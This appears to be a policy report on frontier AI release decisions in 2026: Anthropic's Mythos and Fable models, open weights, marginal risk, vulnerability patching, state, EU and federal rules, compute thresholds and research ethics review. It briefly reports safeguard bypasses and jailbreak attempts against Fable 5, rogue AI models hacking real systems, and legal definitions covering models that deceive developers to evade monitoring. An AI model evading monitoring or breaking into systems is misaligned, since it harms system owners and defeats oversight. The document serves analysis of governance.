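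Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the public version arrived less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop strong enough safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough for general use.

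Anthropic did publish evidence for that decision. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Without a standard set in advance, outsiders couldn't tell whether these results were good enough or whether Anthropic had become more willing to accept the risk.

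The withdrawal on 12 June followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. The government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut out everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

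A hosted release lets a developer withdraw a model quickly, which it could not do after publishing the weights. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and announced the same day that it was removing a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Why Anthropic paused general releases

Anthropic's classifiers later caused another delay. Johnson quotes a November essay in which Dario Amodei says the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. The pause pushed back some launches.

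The pause is separate from the six-week delay in pretraining, which doesn't affect the availability of Anthropic's current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The pause makes sense because the classifiers are the main difference between the public and restricted versions of a model, so if they fail, the public has something close to Mythos. Requests that get past the classifiers can also do more harm as models become more capable, so those that were adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next.

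In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't name the delayed models and, as with the pretraining delay, doesn't set a standard for ending the pause. The cost to Anthropic is also hard to estimate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared, so announcing the delays at least didn't cause the share price to fall.

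### Should developers publish the weights?

Researchers can do much more with a model's weights than with an API. They can examine its internal activity, fine-tune it and repeat each other's experiments. Because Evo 2's developers had published its weights, Wei, Che and colleagues could discover that the model contained more information about viruses than its outputs showed. Solaiman adds that closed development leaves decisions about AI to a few rich organisations, most of them in Western countries, even though those decisions also affect people elsewhere.

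Open weights also help competition. A small company can adapt a model without a larger company's permission and choose where to run it. The small company doesn't have to send its customers' data to the developer.

The strongest recent argument for open weights is independence. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June because of an order from one government, customers around the world lost access. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept its access. For a foreign hospital or ministry, that may matter more than having the most capable model.

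The case against open weights starts from the same facts. Nobody can cut off a criminal's access to the model, just as nobody can cut off a hospital's. The developer can't see misuse, so it may never learn which safeguards failed. Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's refusals, and even filtering the training data, which resists tampering better, only slows an attacker down.

Some researchers propose options between fully open and fully closed release. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) describes proposals for hybrid arrangements, in which outsiders get some parts of a model but not others. Shevlane similarly suggests letting outside researchers study a private model's internal workings without downloading it. Such arrangements could meet many research needs, but they would do little for customers who want independence, since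 the developer or its government could still withdraw access.

### How much harm does a release add?

The argument about open weights often turns on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Some of the harm people could do with a released model would be possible without it. They can already use search engines, textbooks and other models, and someone else may soon release a similar model. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2019 when it considered that people found text from the largest GPT-2 only slightly more credible than text from a smaller version.

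Anthropic made the same kind of argument about the Amazon report. It found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. These results are good evidence that this bypass added very little to what attackers could already do. The tests did not measure the marginal risk of releasing the whole model without safeguards, which Anthropic considered serious.

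If every developer compares its release only with the latest rival, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps growing. For example, Moonshot could point out that Kimi K3.1 Pro did slightly worse on its hacking test than DeepSeek's open model, so publishing Kimi added little risk. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better than Kimi K3. A developer should therefore also consider whether defenders can cope with the level of ability that the releases have reached together.

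Marginal risk also depends on time. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

Suppose a lab has a closed model that would lead to 20 extra serious cyberattacks a month if anyone could run it without safeguards. Open models will match it in 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's range. In the first year, the number of extra attacks would be:

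weights published at once: 20 × 12 = 240

weights withheld: 20 × (12 − 6.5) = 110

Withholding the weights prevents 130 attacks over the 6.5-month gap, and would prevent 60 if the gap were only three months. If defenders use the 6.5 months to fix enough flaws to halve the later attacks, the year's total falls from 110 to 55. They could also fix flaws after an immediate release, but attackers would be using the same model in the meantime.

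The figure of 20 attacks is invented, and nobody has a reliable one. The calculation also assumes that the lab's safeguards hold and that nobody steals the weights. The gap changes quickly. Epoch AI published its estimate a week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap in hacking may now be smaller. But a restricted model such as Mythos starts ahead of the public ones, so open models may need longer to match it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

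### Did defenders use the time?

Companies used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

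Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them:

75 / 530 ≈ 14%

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes figures showing that 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported across all severities, or about 6%, were known to be patched.

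Anthropic had good explanations for some of this. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding work for maintainers who already had too much, and some of them asked it to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Schneier's complaint about missing details is stronger, because outsiders need them to judge whether restricting the model was worthwhile.

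By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 (about 0.6%) were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The percentage is misleading because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, and VulnCheck had noted in September that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings to them. Anthropic's records were also inconsistent, with its dashboard showing 421 patched flaws when its ledger showed 202.

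The ledger also leaves out most of what large companies did. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), but there is no public count of how many the partners fixed.

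VulnCheck's figures for the autumn are harder to dismiss. From September to early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger but recorded only 15 more fixes. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Organisations with staff who could use the time therefore benefited most from it. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. For them, having engineers responsible for the code seems to have mattered more than access to the most capable model. A lab that restricts a model to give defenders time should also pay for people to check reports and write patches. Anthropic has begun to help through a partnership with the Open Source Security Foundation, but the slow pace of fixes suggests that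 maintainers need much more help.

### Who counts as trusted?

Anthropic chose most of its later Glasswing partners because an attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. This approach protects many people through a few organisations, but it leaves small hospitals and town water companies dependent on their suppliers, even if they have unusual software of their own. Anthropic had invited about 200 organisations by June, though it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

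Early access also gives companies a commercial advantage. In April, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, got a tool that smaller competitors didn't have. Nationality became a criterion in June, when the government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 before foreign ones. A foreign partner could meet every security requirement and still lose access first.

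Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer. He replied that governments or independent bodies could decide who gets access. He also doubted that giving everyone a technology makes power more equal. Handcuffs are widely available, but they mostly help the police, and an employee can't use surveillance software on the boss. This argument is good for surveillance but less convincing for cybersecurity, because a small organisation with a capable model can find and fix its own security flaws without needing power over anyone else.

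Anthropic has moved from inviting partners towards letting people apply. Security teams and life scientists can now seek access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Users normally have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse, which may put off a hospital or a government. Anthropic still decides who gets access. Publishing its criteria and letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company would give small applicants a fairer chance and make it harder for Anthropic to favour its own customers.

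## Which checkpoints do governments now require or request?

Anthropic chooses who can use Mythos, but in June 2026 a US government order led the company to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Few laws give a government that kind of power over a model. California and New York require frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report the most serious incidents. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks from their models, and it can tell a company to take a model off the market. The US has no federal law of this kind, so the federal government relies on voluntary agreements and requests, and occasionally on orders.

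### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These developers must assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

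New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, 2026). The rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by Morrison Foerster).

In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies.

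| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| At release | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments | Report to the AI Office on the risks and the reasons for going ahead |
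| Before release | Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | Risk assessment during development, at points the company chooses |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
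| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | None | The Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall it |

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework also breaks the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California therefore could not use the law to stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. A developer can also publish its risk assessment on the day it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

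The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* looks more like a checkpoint, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and the people to contact, so a developer with a dangerous model could fill it in as easily as any other. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements later.

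The EU code comes closer to a real checkpoint. Each company that signs it decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, and agrees to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it stays within that limit. The company also judges whether its model does so, but the AI Office sees the reasoning behind both decisions and can challenge it.

The American penalties are also very small for the companies they cover. For a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine for one violation in California is

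$1 million / $500 million = 0.2% of a year's revenue

The EU could fine the same company €15 million.

### SB 53 after a year

Legislators wrote SB 53 partly to find out how dangerous frontier models are. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes how they risked entrenching rules that don't work if they acted too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they waited for better evidence. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

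Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They also say that California needs to strengthen independent testing, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that improves itself without human help. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.)

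The gap in incident reporting had become obvious that summer, when AI models hacked into real systems. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't cover the incident at OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake. The likely reason is how the law defines a reportable incident. A developer has to report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

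The RAISE Act uses the same definitions, so New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have helped. The EU code asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, such as finished products, rather than the models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that reading this definition literally could defeat the rule's purpose.

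Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies reported in California during the first year. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymised totals until 2027.

California has since added one law that creates a category of government-approved auditors and another that requires people who audit AI to register from 2029 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Neither requires a lab to hire an auditor. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent checks, embedded auditors and emergency shutdown by 16 November. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly.

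### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gives federal agencies a way to examine models with advanced hacking ability before other organisations get them. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the process, which agencies had 60 days to design:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
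2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

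Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered the government three days would still be taking part. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find a problem. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could also attract attackers. The test would also exclude a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

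In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Because the order gives no criteria for trusted partners, a company also can't tell whether it qualifies or why the government turned it down.

Liu wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, do AI and security work for the government, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. The standards institute NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

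Publishing the criteria would have little downside and could help organisations such as small water companies make their case. The research centres would have no financial reason to please a developer, but many rely on contracts with the Defense Department, which also oversees the NSA, so they would be less independent than they appear. They could catch technical errors but might hesitate to dispute the director's decision in public.

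### Requests and orders in 2026

The government soon went beyond the process in the order. In late June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. The request came out of talks with two White House offices that were worried about cybersecurity. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

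OpenAI had little reason to treat this as an ordinary request, because the government had issued its order over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 less than two weeks earlier. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model, while Anthropic says the order covered only foreign nationals. Either way, the government showed that it could interrupt a release without a licensing law. But neither company had a published standard to meet, so a developer preparing a new model couldn't know what evidence would satisfy officials.

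In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to Politico reports described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". The companies released the models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time that month.

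The British institute has usually tested models before release. If it gets a model only after release, its findings can't delay the launch. In a brief initial test of Fable 5, it made progress towards a universal jailbreak. The American review may be equally good, but its central test is classified, while the British results at least gave outsiders something to compare with Anthropic's own claims.

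Companies also agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But a company could show an auditor very little and still say it was working with one. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's own.

### How long does a compute threshold last?

The California, New York and EU rules all identify dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them. Legislators chose this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

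Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, another commenter pointed out that Mythos and Fable could still have used more. Models below 10^26 operations don't count as frontier models in California or New York. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but a less open company could release a similar model without any report.

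Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, the computing needed to match a model that used 10^26 operations when the rule was written will be

operations needed after t years = 10^26 / 6^t

| Years after the rule | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
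| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The computing needed to reach a given ability halves about every four and a half months and falls to a tenth in a little over 15 months. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so at this rate a model just below the EU threshold could match one that had needed 10^26 operations a little over 15 months earlier. President Biden's executive order used the 10^26 figure in October 2023. About three years later, a developer could get the same ability with roughly 1/216 of the computing.

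The sixfold figure is an average and may not hold for a particular area of risk such as virology. Even as training becomes more efficient, a developer that uses more computing with the same methods will usually get a more capable model. A threshold that picks out the largest training runs is therefore still useful, although models below it aren't necessarily safe.

Falling equipment requirements also make it harder to monitor AI development by watching large data centres. backslashN worried that international agreements based on such monitoring would fail sooner than their drafters expected, because a covert project would need less equipment.

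### What could replace the threshold

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions. Under the law, the department should prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A computing threshold meets the first aim better than any test of ability, because a model can't be tested before it is trained. But legislators would have to lower the threshold roughly sixfold every year to keep up, and each cut would cover more harmless models. The revenue limit protects small companies from this, although it also exempts a well-funded lab that has nothing to sell yet.

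Another option is to measure what training has achieved. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting text. Labs would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Better algorithms lower loss just as more computing does, so this measure wouldn't go out of date the way a limit on computing does.

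Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in response. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a rule based only on loss would miss hacking skills that a model acquired at that stage, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Labs' figures would also be comparable only if they measured loss on the same text.

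Governments could also look at what happens inside labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Governments could use these figures to detect fast progress before any one model crosses a threshold.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the last of these might work. Companies would log how many chip-hours each task uses, classify the tasks and publish the totals. In one example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise one kind of work as another. They think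 stricter auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

None of these measures is enough on its own. A law could use companies' size and spending to decide which ones to watch, then use tests of their models to decide which safeguards to require. Such a law would be harder to write than one based on a single number, and regulators would need people who can interpret the tests.

### What Amodei wants Congress to require

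Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have made AI a priority. On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*; Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

| Principle | What it would require | Closest existing measure |
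|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | SB 53's reports at release and on internal use |
| Testing | Mandatory tests by the government or licensed testers, with government power to block training, internal use or release | Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary and covers only hacking |
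| Embedded evaluators | Roughly the access of an employee at every frontier company | Voluntary agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve future ones | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Pacing | No training or deployment above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security | The EU code, under which each company sets its own limit |

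The second principle would create a full checkpoint, because someone outside the company would judge the evidence and could block the model. A government might abuse this power to punish a company or favour its rival, so Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The customer-by-customer approvals for GPT-5.6 are a good argument for such a process, since they show that the government already influences releases without one.

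A common objection is that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei answers that the US can keep its lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, denying China remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights from theft. The case for strict domestic rules therefore depends partly on how well these other policies work.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes the opposite objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks of AI very small. In his view, even the best current practice at Anthropic is "woefully inadequate", so requiring every lab to match it wouldn't be enough. The fifth principle could answer this objection if Congress set demanding safety requirements. But a regulator would need a reliable way to measure both capability and safety, and Kaplan's doubts about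 loss show that the labs are far from agreeing on how to measure even capability.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* focuses on when models above a chosen level of capability may be developed. The project had previously proposed international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but now suggests that regulating domestically first may be better.

Any bill also needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate after the midterms.

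### A federal test without the power to refuse

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a milder proposal that would require the government to test each frontier model before release. Developers would have to submit their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI could report a danger but couldn't block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead.

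This would avoid giving officials a veto that they might misuse, and a deadline would protect companies from indefinite delay. The public might also learn of a danger in time to pressure the developer. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the test would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. An understaffed agency would miss deadlines, and models would reach users untested.

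The framework also assumes that a new industry of private assessors will do much of the testing. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs. Amodei's version allows either kind of tester but gives the government the power to act on their findings.

The other major dispute is whether a federal law should replace state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies would have fewer conflicting rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already set different deadlines for reporting the same incident, and more states may write their own versions.

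Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and would allow a federal law to override state rules only on the specific matters it covers. For frontier models, state rules have so far differed little enough that a company could follow the stricter one. A weak federal law that overrode the states could prevent California from closing the gap that the summer's hacking incidents exposed.

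## How could universities, conferences and journals change AI research?

The strictest duties in the California, New York and EU laws apply to developers of very large models, so they don't cover most AI research. A university group can publish a new training method, or a new way to break a model's safeguards, without asking a regulator. But funders, university ethics boards, conferences and journals already review research at several stages, mostly for its scientific quality or its treatment of participants, and some have begun to ask what harm the results could do.

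### What each review can still change

Reviews can change a project most when they happen early. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, argue that researchers should consider ethics at the start of a project, before decisions about data, models and tests become hard to reverse.

| Point of review | What reviewers can still change | What they can't easily change |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The research question, data, partners and tests | Very little |
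| Project approval | How researchers recruit and protect people and handle their data | The aim of the project |
| Submission | The discussion of risks, and which code, data or weights come with the paper | The experiments |
| Publication | When each part comes out, and who gets it | Anything already public |

Researchers often post a draft of a paper, called a preprint, online before a conference has reviewed it. A conference that rejects a dangerous paper may therefore be unable to keep it from the public.

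### Why university ethics boards miss most AI risks

At US universities, an institutional review board has to approve research on people before it begins. The system grew out of the 1979 Belmont Report, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government researchers left Black men untreated for decades. The boards therefore protect research participants. Training a model on web pages or looking for ways around its refusals often involves no participants, and Bernstein and colleagues report that many boards decline to review such work.

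Even when a study involves people, under US rules the board should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Suppose a team pays volunteers to find out whether a chatbot helps beginners plan laboratory work with viruses. The board would examine the volunteers' consent, safety and privacy, but not the chance that an attacker could use the results to choose a chatbot.

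Universities could ask for wider rules for institutional review boards, but Bernstein and colleagues see some advantage in working outside the boards. Complex regulations determine much of what a board does, which can produce paperwork without making research more ethical. A new panel can change its procedure as it learns. Microsoft Research has run a broader review of this kind since 2013, covering effects on communities and societies.

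### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to cover issues that the university's ethics board doesn't. Researchers who win a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) must complete the review before they receive the money.

Applicants submit a statement, often about a page long, with their proposal. It describes the project's risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and how its design will reduce them. In early versions, researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began asking them what they would do about it. The institute judges scientific merit first and sends the proposals it wants to fund to the panel. At least two academics read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most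 worrying proposals. It clears some with comments and asks other applicants to respond, sometimes more than once. As a last resort it can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked the applicants for all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones to respond, and eventually supported every project. In 26 of the smaller projects, panel members raised risks that the applicants hadn't mentioned. The organisers then surveyed the leaders of the smaller projects, and leaders from 23 of the 35 projects replied. Of these leaders, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again.

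Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made because of the review, and one of them had rewritten the main research question to put privacy first. Six expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun, and five reported no change. The remaining researcher thought the panel's questions about data collection could have made a difference if they had come before the project collected its data.

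These are the researchers' own accounts, and the organisers had no record of their attitudes beforehand. A few had applied partly because of the review, so they were probably more receptive than most.

The panel was less demanding about misuse. One team wanted to build models for remote sensing (measuring the Earth from satellites or aircraft) to help with environmental work. It acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use the models for surveillance, but argued that these governments could already build their own. It also promised to work only on sustainability, though this wouldn't bind anyone else who obtained the models. The panel replied that the team's argument rested on an assumption and suggested further steps, then cleared the project without asking for a response.

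By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Deliberate misuse was the second most common concern, raised in 61% of the institute's projects, after bias at 80%. In one project, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, which someone could also use to look for poisons. They offered to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel asked them to do more. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel for help while they could still change the project. The panel then began developing its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

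The Stanford group was writing to the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of university research, which had asked for advice on research ethics. Applicants to the foundation already have to describe how their work could benefit society. The group recommended also asking about possible harm, and adding one or two reviewers to existing panels instead of creating a separate process. A national funder would reach far more researchers than one institute can. It would not cover companies that pay for their own research, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require a similar review before providing other resources, such as interns or staff positions.

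### What authors wrote about their own impact

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which choose papers through peer review. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

The average statement had 169 words, about one short paragraph. Some 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by stating "Not applicable". NeurIPS allowed this for work with no foreseeable application, and about a quarter of papers on theory and optimization took the option, compared with 2% of papers on applications. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337 words. It made up more than a third of everything written in the 35 statements on language processing, which averaged 340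 words:

4,337 / (35 × 340) ≈ 36%

Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Counting words is a crude test, since a "false positive" isn't a benefit, but the result fits the authors' incentives. Their careers depend on getting papers accepted, and they had little to gain by telling reviewers how their work could hurt someone.

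Researchers also had little help writing broader impact statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as limited and cites research in which authors were unsure how reviewers would assess the statements and wanted examples to follow.

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. The checklist includes questions about good scientific practice and one about whether the paper discusses possible negative effects on society. It covers more subjects than the statement did, but an author can fill it in quickly.

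The studies of the 2020 statements examined what authors wrote, so they can't show whether anyone changed an experiment or held back a result. Ashurst and colleagues found some authors who had investigated the ethical problems thoroughly, and even among theory papers, 75% included an attempt at a statement. The requirement seems to have prompted willing researchers to think about harm but done little to persuade the others.

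### The conference rules in 2026

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading machine learning conferences. All three ask authors to consider harm, but they differ in what authors have to write and in what happens to papers they don't accept.

| | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of harm | Checklist required, separate section optional | Expected for risks directly tied to the work | Ethics statement optional, up to one page |
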